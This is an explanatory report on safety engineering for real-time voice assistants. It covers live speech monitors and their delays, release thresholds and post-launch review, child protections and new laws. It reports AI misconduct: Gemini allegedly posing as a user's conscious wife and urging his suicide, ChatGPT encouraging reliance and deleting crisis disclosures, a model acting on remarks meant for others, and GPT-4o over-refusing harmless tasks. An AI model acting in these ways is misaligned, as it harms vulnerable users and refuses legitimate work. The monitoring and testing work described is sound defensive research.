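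1. The system transcribes the user's speech as it arrives. It may also analyse the sound for signs that a transcript leaves out, such as a child's voice.
2. The monitor checks what the user has said so far.
3. When the model answers, the monitor checks the answer too.
4. If something looks unsafe, the system chooses a response. It can steer the model towards a safer answer, interrupt it, play a spoken safety message, show support resources on the screen or, in higher-risk cases, end the call.

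OpenAI doesn't explain how it detects unsafe speech, but Kang, Fang and Li (2026), in *AudioGuard*, published a complete design. One part listens for child or celebrity voices and for sounds such as gunfire or screams. The other transcribes the speech and classifies the words. Simple rules then combine the two scores:

block if child-voice score ≥ threshold A and sexual-content score ≥ threshold B

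A monitor that reads only a transcript can't apply this rule, and it can miss some speech entirely. In *Bug Report*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reports that two or three times in about two weeks of testing, GPT-Realtime-2 spoke nonsense that didn't appear in the transcript. This is one person's account, but a team can check for the same fault by transcribing the recorded audio again and comparing the two transcripts.

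Full-duplex speech also makes monitoring harder. When OpenAI's server divides the conversation into turns, it keeps both a quick, provisional record and a slower, final one, according to Uberti and Malkani. A monitor that uses the provisional record may act on words the system later corrects, while one that waits for the final record acts late. Uberti and Malkani don't specify which record the live safety checks use.

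### How many words get out

At 150 words a minute, or 2.5 words a second, the user hears this much before a monitor running alongside the voice can act:

words heard = 2.5 × (time to check − time the audio is held back)

If audio plays while a 0.8-second check runs, the user hears two words before the check finishes. Holding all audio for 0.8 seconds prevents this but delays every reply, including harmless ones, by the same amount.

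Kang and colleagues measured how long several checks took per recording. The table also shows how each check would affect an assistant that normally starts speaking after 0.39 seconds, as Google's newest model reportedly does.

| Checking system | Time to check | Accuracy | Words heard if nothing is held back | Start of reply if everything is held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3n | 0.82 s | 52% | 2.1 | 1.21 s |
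| AudioGuard | 1.42 s | 87% | 3.6 | 1.81 s |
| GPT-Audio | 2.54 s | 67% | 6.4 | 2.93 s |
| Gemini 3 | 3.25 s | 74% | 8.1 | 3.64 s |

AudioGuard's accuracy advantage comes mostly from the team's own benchmark. On four outside test sets, it averaged 88% and Gemini 3 averaged 84%. The times are also only a rough guide, because AudioGuard ran on a local chip while GPT-Audio and Gemini 3 ran over the internet, and all the systems checked complete recordings rather than live speech.

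A monitor also needs enough words to judge. OpenAI's *Building Voice Agents*, a guide for developers using its Realtime models, sets output checks to run every 100 characters of transcript by default. At about six characters a word, including the space, that is:

100 / 6 ≈ 17 words, or 6.7 seconds of speech

The transcript usually runs ahead of the voice, so OpenAI says the check can often stop unsafe speech before the user hears it. But if the model generates speech only as fast as it plays, the user could hear all 17 words before the check starts.

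### Before, during or in mid-sentence

Developers can combine three approaches:

| | What it does well | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Check before speaking | The user hears none of an answer that the monitor catches | Every reply starts later |
| Check while speaking, then steer | The conversation continues without a break | The user hears the start of the unsafe answer |
| Cancel in mid-sentence | Speech stops as soon as the check finishes | The user hears a fragment, which may mislead |

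The least resource-intensive check before the assistant speaks covers only the user's request. LiteLLM's *Realtime API Guardrails* describes software that screens the transcript of each user turn before the model answers. This can stop a request for dangerous instructions, but not a dangerous answer to an innocent question about medicine.

Checking the answer one sentence at a time reduces the delay. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on text, using a system that releases each sentence only after checking it, while the model writes the next one. A 15-word sentence takes six seconds to say, longer than any check in the table above, so only the first sentence would add a noticeable wait, provided the model can generate speech that far ahead. If the user interrupts, the assistant has to discard any queued speech.

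SentGuard caught 90.5% of unsafe replies within two sentences. Checking each token (a word or part of a word) is faster but gives unstable results, because fragments carry little meaning. Checking the whole reply gives the monitor the most context but comes too late for speech.

A check on part of a reply has to work without the rest, a limit that *FreoStream* (2026) also points out. For example, "You should stop taking it" might continue "if you get a rash, and call your doctor". *Predict, Don't React* (2026) tries to overcome this limit by training a monitor to forecast where a partial reply is heading. The monitor intervened on time more often than a comparable system, but this result comes only from tests on text.

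Yu's blog post *Safety Is Harder for Real-Time Voice AI*, published by a company that sells voice-agent tools, suggests holding back 0.2 to 0.5 seconds of audio and making the rest cancellable. With half a second held back, a check as slow as AudioGuard's would let out 2.3 words instead of 3.6.

Cancelling a sentence partway through can make it more dangerous. If the assistant stops "Take two more tablets only if your doctor agrees" after "tablets", the user has heard an instruction to take more. After any cancellation, the assistant should say something like "Please don't act on what I just said." Testers need to keep the audio, because OpenAI's Realtime models don't keep a final transcript of a reply that someone interrupts.

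### When the safeguard gets it wrong

Wrongly ending a call may do more harm than the answer it was meant to prevent. Suppose a man says he has taken a whole packet of sleeping tablets. If the monitor treats this as a high-risk conversation and hangs up, he is alone again and may not call anyone else. Ending the call makes sense when someone keeps asking for help with a weapon, but when someone is in crisis, the assistant should stay on the line. It should say the emergency number aloud, in case they can't see the screen, and encourage them to call it.

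OpenAI says it adapted ChatGPT's self-harm support for voice, including crisis helplines. Among the risks that lead to the end of a call, it specifies only potentially harmful conversations about biology and chemistry.

Acting too late is also dangerous. In *Expert and Interdisciplinary Analysis of AI-Driven Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, experts found that the text chatbots Wysa and Replika took too long to recognise a crisis and needed users to state the risk directly. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* cites a test of more than 1,000 crisis messages sent to five companion apps, in which over half the replies were unhelpful or risky.

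False alarms are likely to be common, as they are for distress detectors. SentGuard wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe replies. If errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a call with 20 safe replies would be:

1 − (1 − 0.0741)²⁰ ≈ 79%

Everyday calls would probably trigger fewer false alarms, because the test sets include safe replies chosen to be confusing. But even a much lower rate would be too high for a monitor that ends the call at every alarm. Overcautious systems can also refuse harmless tasks. *A Preliminary Exploration with GPT-4o Voice Mode* (2025) found that GPT-4o declined tasks such as naming the genre of a piece of music.

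A team can test its monitor with these kinds of call:

- **Unsafe answers.** Mark the first dangerous word and count how many more words the caller hears on the recording.
- **Harmless calls that sound alarming.** A nurse asks about overdoses, or a film with gunshots plays in the background. The benchmark by Kang and colleagues includes cases like these.
- **Crises that emerge gradually.** The caller hints at suicide, then says it plainly. Check when the assistant responds, what it says and whether the line stays open.
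- **Wrong interventions.** The caller explains that they were quoting a song. Check whether the conversation recovers.
- **Danger that calls for an interruption.** The user describes doing something hazardous. *DuplexAct* (2026) tests whether the assistant breaks in and names the risk.

The team should repeat the calls in every language it supports. It can then run the monitor on real calls from consenting users, logging what the monitor would have done without letting it act. OpenAI used a similar test to check GPT-Live's performance before launch. People should review every call the monitor would have ended.

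### Breaks, time limits and handing over to a person

Break reminders and time limits are meant to reduce compulsive use. OpenAI's launch announcement and system card for GPT-Live mention neither. OpenAI's Realtime service limits a session to 60 minutes, but for technical reasons, and an application can start a new session. GPT-Live can move a long call to a fresh copy of the model without a pause, so nothing in the design forces a user to stop.

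Researchers don't know how much of the link between heavy use and loneliness comes from the use itself, which weakens the case for limits. A limit could also cut someone off at the worst moment. A reminder is a gentler first step, and the assistant should give it between topics and accept the user's answer. The study proposed earlier, which would give some participants a daily limit, could show whether limits help.

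Some callers need to speak to a person. OpenAI Presence, a service for businesses built on GPT-Live-1, can transfer a caller to staff, but OpenAI has published no results for this feature. The assistant should stay on the line until someone answers, and pass on what the caller has said so that the caller doesn't have to repeat it. Testers should test the handoff at 3 a.m., when there may be nobody to take the call.

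Users also need to know in advance whom the system might alert. In *Co-design of a single session intervention chatbot for people on waitlists*, a study of a text chatbot for people awaiting eating disorder treatment, participants with experience of the illness wanted the chatbot to tell users at the start that it would alert someone, such as a doctor, if it identified a risk. Psychologists wanted it to make clear that it was not a crisis service. A prototype that offered crisis resources throughout reassured both groups.

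Parents can block ChatGPT Voice for their teenagers, and OpenAI may notify parents with linked accounts if a teenager shows signs of self-harm or suicidal intent. An alert could save a life, but a teenager who expects one may stop mentioning self-harm or suicidal thoughts.

### Microphones, cameras and other people in the room

A full-duplex assistant's microphone can pick up people who never agreed to talk to it. *VoiceGuard* (2026), a prototype robot arm for wheelchairs, limits this by sending audio to the cloud only after the user says "Hey Rudi". A separate detector on the device always listens for a stop command and works even if the network or the AI model fails. Any assistant that controls a physical device should have a stop command like this.

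A wake phrase doesn't help once a call has begun. In *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers* (2026), a model acted on 41% of recorded remarks meant for someone else. This fell to 7–10% when a separate step judged whether the speaker was addressing the assistant and how risky the action was. One version of that step that used only a transcript let through 21.6%. The main drawback was that the assistant asked more questions.

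Muting also needs testing, because the mute function in OpenAI's developer tools works with one type of connection but not another. With the second type, the application has to stop sending audio itself. A tester can press mute, speak, and check whether the device still sends any audio.

An assistant that uses a camera should ask before turning it on, show clearly when it is on, and turn it off when the user closes the view. Blind users need an audible signal, and visitors need one they can notice without looking at the user's screen. A light or label alone may not be enough, since Gausen and colleagues warn that people stop noticing indicators as they get used to them. The user's consent doesn't cover a friend who walks into view, so the camera should be easy to pause by voice.

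### What has published evidence

| Safeguard | Published results | Announced without results |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping to a preset voice | OpenAI's 2024 figures for GPT-4o | GPT-Live's version |
| Admitting to being an AI | Tests of several text and voice models | |
| Live monitoring | AudioGuard on recordings, SentGuard on text | GPT-Live's monitor |
| Crisis support and parent alerts | | GPT-Live's versions |
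| Handing over to a person | | OpenAI Presence |
| Ignoring bystanders | Tests on recorded speech | |

The largest gap is in live monitoring. OpenAI has not published how often GPT-Live's monitor catches unsafe speech, how many words users hear before it does, or how many harmless calls it ends.

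## Deciding on release and watching what happens afterwards

Someone has to decide in advance which test results are good enough for a public release, and someone needs the power to hold the launch if the assistant falls short. The team also has to keep checking after release, because some failures are too rare to appear in any test and every update can introduce new ones.

### Setting thresholds before the results arrive

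A release threshold is a result that the assistant must reach before launch. The team should write its thresholds down before it sees any scores, because people under deadline pressure tend to find reasons why the score they got is acceptable. A voice assistant might have thresholds like these:

| Test | Example of a threshold | If the assistant misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on a wrong dose without confirming it | No cases in 300 trials | No release |
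| Offers help to a caller in crisis | At least 95% of replies | No release |
| Emotional reliance | At most 5 points worse than the current version | Fix it, or collect more evidence |
| Cuts callers off when they pause | At most 1 pause in 20 | Release, and fix it in the next update |

The pass mark also has to allow for chance. On a test of 201 prompts, a 95% pass mark permits 10 misses, but a model with a true failure rate of 6 or 7% could easily miss 10 or fewer. To be reasonably sure that the true success rate is at least 95%, the team should allow no more than 4 misses. A model with a true success rate of exactly 95% would miss 4 or fewer less than 3% of the time.

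### When one score falls and the others rise

GPT-Live-1 is an example of this problem. On the production prompts described earlier, it averaged 0.93 across six categories, up from 0.89 for Advanced Voice Mode, but it scored lower on emotional reliance, at 0.82 compared with 0.88. A team that looked only at the average would have missed this drop, so each serious category needs its own threshold.

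OpenAI described the fall as not statistically significant. A stricter rule makes the team show that the new model is not much worse:

lowest plausible change = measured change − 1.645 × standard error

The model passes if this figure is above the limit the team has set, such as −0.05. GPT-Live-1 would have failed at that limit with any number of prompts, because its measured score fell by 0.06. If a new model is as good as the old one, a larger test gives it a better chance of passing. When both have a true score of 0.88, the team needs about 520 prompts per model to give the new one an 80% chance.

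There is a reasonable case for releasing GPT-Live-1 anyway, because delay would have kept people on Advanced Voice Mode, which failed more than twice as often on the production prompts about self-harm. A team in this position could release the new model with a safeguard for the category where its score fell, such as a less intimate default manner, and set a date for retesting. It should also record who accepted the risk and why. OpenAI gives no pass mark for these scores and does not explain how it weighed the fall against the gains.

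### Who can stop a launch

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, reviewed the GPT-Live launch. It concluded that neither voice model, working without delegation, could plausibly reach the "High" level in biological and chemical risk, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. These are the categories in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for the most severe risks. The group makes recommendations under that policy, and the company's leadership decides.

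None of the three categories covers emotional reliance, manipulation or missed crises. OpenAI once tracked persuasion too, but *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk in April 2025. OpenAI published a second policy in May 2026 to meet new laws on the most advanced models. These laws are different from the companion chatbot laws described below.

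Other companies' policies have a similar focus. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares policies for managing severe risks and finds that nine developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Amazon, set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Such thresholds can affect releases. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of Astra, which is not a voice model, because of its "critical" cybersecurity capabilities, according to TechSpot. But a voice model could still be bad for lonely people even if it passed all of these reviews.

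Google's model card for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live also gives no passing thresholds for everyday harms, so outsiders can't tell what result would have made either company hold back a voice model. A smaller developer can do better with little extra work by publishing its thresholds along with its scores, and by giving the final say on safety to someone who isn't responsible for the launch date.

### Releasing in stages

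In a staged release, a small group gets the assistant first, and the team widens access if nothing serious goes wrong. The team can also hold back features. GPT-Live launched without a camera or the ability to run code, and with little access to tools of its own. OpenAI said it would reassess the cybersecurity risks before adding more tools.

A stage has to be large enough to reveal the failures it is meant to catch. Suppose 10,000 people make five calls a week for two weeks, or 100,000 calls in all, and a dangerous failure happens once in 100,000 calls:

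chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^100,000 ≈ 63%

If the team notices only half of such failures, its chance of learning about one falls to about 39%. Two weeks without a detected failure is therefore weak evidence about rare harms, and even weaker evidence about emotional reliance, which can take months to develop.

Enthusiasts who volunteer for an early trial are unlikely to include many frightened callers, people with severe speech disorders or widowers who talk to the assistant every night. The team should deliberately recruit some people from these groups and have staff available to help them.

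### Estimating how often it fails

The simplest way to estimate how often an assistant fails in ordinary use is to review a random sample of calls, but this wastes most of the reviewers' time when failures are rare. A more efficient method is to sample the calls that a live monitor flagged and the calls it didn't flag, then combine the results:

failures = flagged calls × share of flagged sample that failed + other calls × share of other sample that failed

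Suppose, using invented numbers, that a monitor flags 5,000 of a million calls. Reviewers find 100 failures in 500 flagged calls, and one failure in 2,000 of the others:

5,000 × 100/500 + 995,000 × 1/2,000 ≈ 1,000 + 500 = 1,500 failures

The second part of that total is very uncertain because the sample contained only one failure. The true number of failures among the unflagged calls could plausibly be anywhere from about 13 to 2,800. A team that reviewed only flagged calls would report 1,000 failures and not know how many its monitor had missed.

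Reviewers should listen only to calls that users have agreed to share. People who agree may have less intimate conversations than those who refuse, so the sample could understate emotional reliance. The team can partly check for this bias by comparing the two groups on measures that don't require listening, such as call length and time of day. A default setting is also a poor way to get a child's consent. *ChatGPT for Teens*, a risk assessment by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, notes that voice mode is on by default under ChatGPT's parental controls, and that OpenAI may review shared clips and use them for training.

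User reports can reveal problems nobody thought to test for. They can't measure how common a problem is, because most people who have a bad call never report it, and someone who depends on the assistant may not think anything is wrong. Badly timed requests for feedback can also do harm. One Common Sense Media tester posed as a teenager who had been awake for four days and was hearing voices, and ChatGPT asked which of two replies the user preferred. It asked another tester for an app-store rating an hour into a conversation about disordered eating. A voice assistant should never ask users to rate a call after a crisis.

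OpenAI says it uses the same monitoring, human review and enforcement for GPT-Live as for its text models. It ends some dangerous calls and can make the service worse for people who keep abusing it. But banning someone may not keep them out. *Google Gemini was a deadly ‘AI wife’ for this 36-year-old* (O'Brien, 2026) describes a Canadian case in which OpenAI banned an account over violent content in 2025, and its owner used a second one. She killed eight people the following February. OpenAI said it had considered alerting the police.

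### Checking each update

A team should rerun its tests after every update, including updates to parts of the system that users never hear. GPT-Live's answers can change when OpenAI replaces the background model, even if the voice model stays the same. Changes to the instructions, the monitor or the telephone connection can also affect how the system performs.

Comparing last month's scores with this month's can mislead, because several things may have changed in between. Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT before and after the launch of its teen version, using the same prompts on the same kinds of account, but it acknowledges that OpenAI could have changed the underlying model between July and late September. A developer can avoid this problem by keeping the old version available and randomly assigning test calls to the old or new version during the same week.

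The team should also add confirmed failures from real use to the tests, but keep some test prompts hidden from the people who train the model. Otherwise, scores may rise because the model has learned the test. The team should also decide beforehand what would make it return to the old version. A rise in complaints might justify an investigation, but one confirmed case of the assistant urging a caller to harm themselves should be enough to withdraw the update.

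### The lawsuit over Jonathan Gavalas

The best-known case involving a real-time voice assistant is a lawsuit against Google. Joel Gavalas filed it on 4 March 2026 in federal court in San Jose, California, over the death of his son Jonathan, a 36-year-old from Florida. He accuses Google and its parent company, Alphabet, of negligence and designing a defective product.

Jonathan Gavalas began using Gemini in August 2025. *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* (Bloomberg Government) reports his family's claim that its tone changed after he started using Gemini Live. *Gemini Said They Could Only Be Together if He Killed Himself* (Jargon, 2026) reports that he also upgraded to a version with "affective dialog", a feature that responds to emotion in the user's voice. When he first heard it, he told it, "You're way too real."

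The lawsuit alleges that Gemini presented itself as his conscious wife and sent him on armed missions near Miami's airport to obtain a robot body for it. When the missions failed, it allegedly persuaded him that he could join it by dying. He died on 2 October 2025. The complaint also alleges that his account set off 38 flags for self-harm and violence and that nobody intervened, according to AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC*. His father's lawyer has said it is unclear whether the most alarming conversations reached a human reviewer.

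In *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit*, Google offers its sympathies and says it designed Gemini not to encourage violence or suggest self-harm. It says Gemini told Gavalas it was an AI and referred him to a crisis hotline "many times", but acknowledges that AI models are not perfect.

Google asked the judge to dismiss the case in May 2026. According to MLex's *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide* (2026), Google argues that the claims are about what the chatbot said, not how Google designed it, and that product liability law doesn't fit ideas and their effect on listeners. It also argues that such claims raise difficult questions about free speech. No court had tested the allegations at that stage, and a ruling on the motion would not settle whether they are true, because the judge considers only whether the claims would hold up in law if the alleged facts were true.

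The transcripts reviewed by Jargon support part of each side's account. Gemini reminded Gavalas several times that it was a language model doing role play, and sometimes tried to end the conversation, but the story then resumed. In the final conversation, it directed him to a hotline a couple of times. Gemini would have passed a test that only checked whether it said it was an AI and gave a hotline number. Testers should also check what the assistant does in the ten minutes after a reminder or referral, and whether it goes back to the same story the next day.

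It is much harder to tell what difference the voice made. The logs fill about 2,000 printed pages, and the news reports don't separate spoken exchanges from typed ones. Jargon cites researchers who suspect that voice could blur the line between chatbots and people, but their general theory isn't evidence that this happened here.

### Other incidents

Other families have sued AI companies over deaths. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google settled a Florida case over the death of a 14-year-old boy, according to Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026). A settlement does not establish that a company caused a death. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine and the heirs of Suzanne Adams are suing OpenAI. Adams' son killed her after ChatGPT allegedly reinforced his delusions. Neither Axios nor O'Brien says voice played a part in these cases.

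There is even less public evidence about live video. In the studies described earlier, researchers were nearby when blind and low-vision users encountered failures. Nobody outside the companies can tell whether serious accidents are rare or just unreported. A useful incident record would note whether the person was speaking, typing or using a camera, which version of the assistant they had, and what its monitor did.

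Axios points out that court rulings could force companies to tighten their safeguards even if Congress passes no new law. If judges accept that a chatbot's design can be defective, a company's internal thresholds and the reasons it gave for overriding them would probably become evidence.

### What tests of ChatGPT for Teens found

Children and teenagers are especially hard to protect because they may hide a problem from their parents, lie about their age or mistake a friendly voice for a friend. Many have used AI chatbots, including 67% of the Americans aged 9 to 17 in a 2026 survey by Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) reports that three in four teenagers used AI for companionship, a category that includes emotional support. Neither figure measures how many of them talk to an assistant aloud.

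On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections and features for users aged 13 to 17, including alerts to parents and limits on friend-like behaviour. Common Sense Media ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after, and rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. It did not test voice mode, so its results are only a guide to what testers should look for in speech.

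Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance which of 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource. They chose 201, and the testers then compared ChatGPT's replies:

| Reply included | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Any professional, medical or crisis resource | 77% | 74% |
| Advice to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

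The fall in hotline referrals is probably real, since it is more than twice the standard error. The fall from 77% to 74% could easily be chance, but both figures are far below the 95% that Common Sense Media requires for severe harms. However, ChatGPT refused sexual and romantic role play in these tests, and clinicians judged much of its mental health advice sound.

Replies also became about half as long, and the share that contained a question fell from nearly all to 13%. Asking fewer questions would matter a great deal in speech. If a caller has taken some pills, an assistant that doesn't ask what they took may never learn how urgent the situation is.

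ChatGPT also continued to speak like a friend. When a tester said their friends thought they talked to it too much, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me." The same words may be more persuasive in a warm voice, and teenagers can choose the voice and how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's style is, according to Common Sense Media's *What We Still Need to Know About the New ChatGPT for Teens*.

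Testers discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, and the parents' accounts received no alerts. Weeks of testing on older accounts produced four. Common Sense Media concluded that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is.

OpenAI said during a factual review that a parent's and teenager's accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, and it updated its help page to say so. This weakens the experiment, since some of the accounts had been linked for less time. But others had been linked for longer, so the delay doesn't explain all the missing alerts. OpenAI also defended the "Show me the answer" button in its tutoring mode, saying it gives teenagers a choice about how they learn. *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Dupré, 2026) quotes Common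 Sense Media's Robbie Torney as saying the teen version "isn't actually acting that differently" from the old one.

Age checks are another weak point. Testers using accounts registered to 19-year-olds sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days, and some said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the stated age but never switched on the teen protections. OpenAI's listed signals for estimating age include conversation topics and times of use but not the sound of a voice, which could be another reason to test the age checks.

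The parental controls don't let parents read their teenager's chats, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*. A team that offers voice to teenagers should repeat the 201 prompts as speech, using young actors or adult voices that sound young, and check whether the assistant says the hotline number aloud. The team should also have a tester disclose a crisis and then say "I was joking". When a Common Sense Media tester described signs of psychosis and then claimed to be joking, ChatGPT agreed to remove the disclosures from its memory, although it still recommended talking to an adult.

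### Toys that talk

Children too young to type can use a talking toy. The toy may have no screen to show a warning or a hotline number, and a parent in the next room hears only part of the conversation.

The consumer groups Fairplay and U.S. PIRG warned against AI toys in November 2025, after tests found that some produced sexually explicit content, according to Particle.news' *New Tests Find AI Chatbots and Toys Unsafe for Children*. One of these toys was Kumma, a teddy bear made by FoloToy. OpenAI, whose model the bear used, suspended FoloToy's access, but the bear was back on sale within weeks. The tests show that such failures happen but don't measure how often.

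Tests of a toy should last at least an hour, since a child may talk to it all afternoon. They should include mumbled and half-finished sentences, secrets, questions about knives and medicines, and a child who says "I have to go to bed now". A company that makes only the underlying model should test the finished toys too, because a toymaker's instructions can change how the model behaves.

### Legal duties now in force

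**The European Union.** Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers to design assistants so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The disclosure must be clear, accessible and made by the time of the first interaction, so an assistant on a phone line should say that it is an AI in its opening words. The Act also requires providers to mark synthetic audio and video in a form that software can detect. A watermark like the one in GPT-Live's audio can help meet this requirement. The additional duties described earlier apply to assistants that infer emotions.

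**California.** The state's companion chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over several conversations. The operator must:

- tell users that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human
- have a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, refer users at risk to crisis services, and publish the procedure
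- tell users it knows to be minors that they are talking to an AI, and by default remind them at least every three hours to take a break
- take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for minors or telling them to engage in sexual conduct.

From July 2027, operators must also report each year on their crisis referrals. People harmed by a violation can sue for damages.

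The law exempts customer-service bots and some smart speakers. A speaker loses the exemption if it sustains a relationship across conversations or is likely to provoke an emotional response, so a talking bear that remembers a child's name and says it missed her probably isn't exempt. Designers should make the break timer count time across all of a user's conversations. Common Sense Media saw only two break reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts to ChatGPT for Teens, both in single long chats, and none in three-hour sessions split across several chats.

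**China.** Rules on AI services that imitate human personality and emotional interaction took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft rules, which China's internet regulator published in December 2025, required providers to tell users they were talking to an AI, remind them to pause after two hours of continuous use, and let them leave easily. An assistant that pleads with a user who says goodbye would probably conflict with that last requirement. The draft also called for a person to take over the conversation when a user spoke of suicide, and for a guardian's consent before a service offered emotional companionship to a minor. A team launching in China should check these details against the final text.

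The draft also told providers to watch for signs of extreme emotion and dependence. In the EU, an assistant that did this by analysing the user's voice could fall under the rules on emotion recognition. A company that sells the same assistant in both places may therefore need to offer some features in only one of them and test each version separately.
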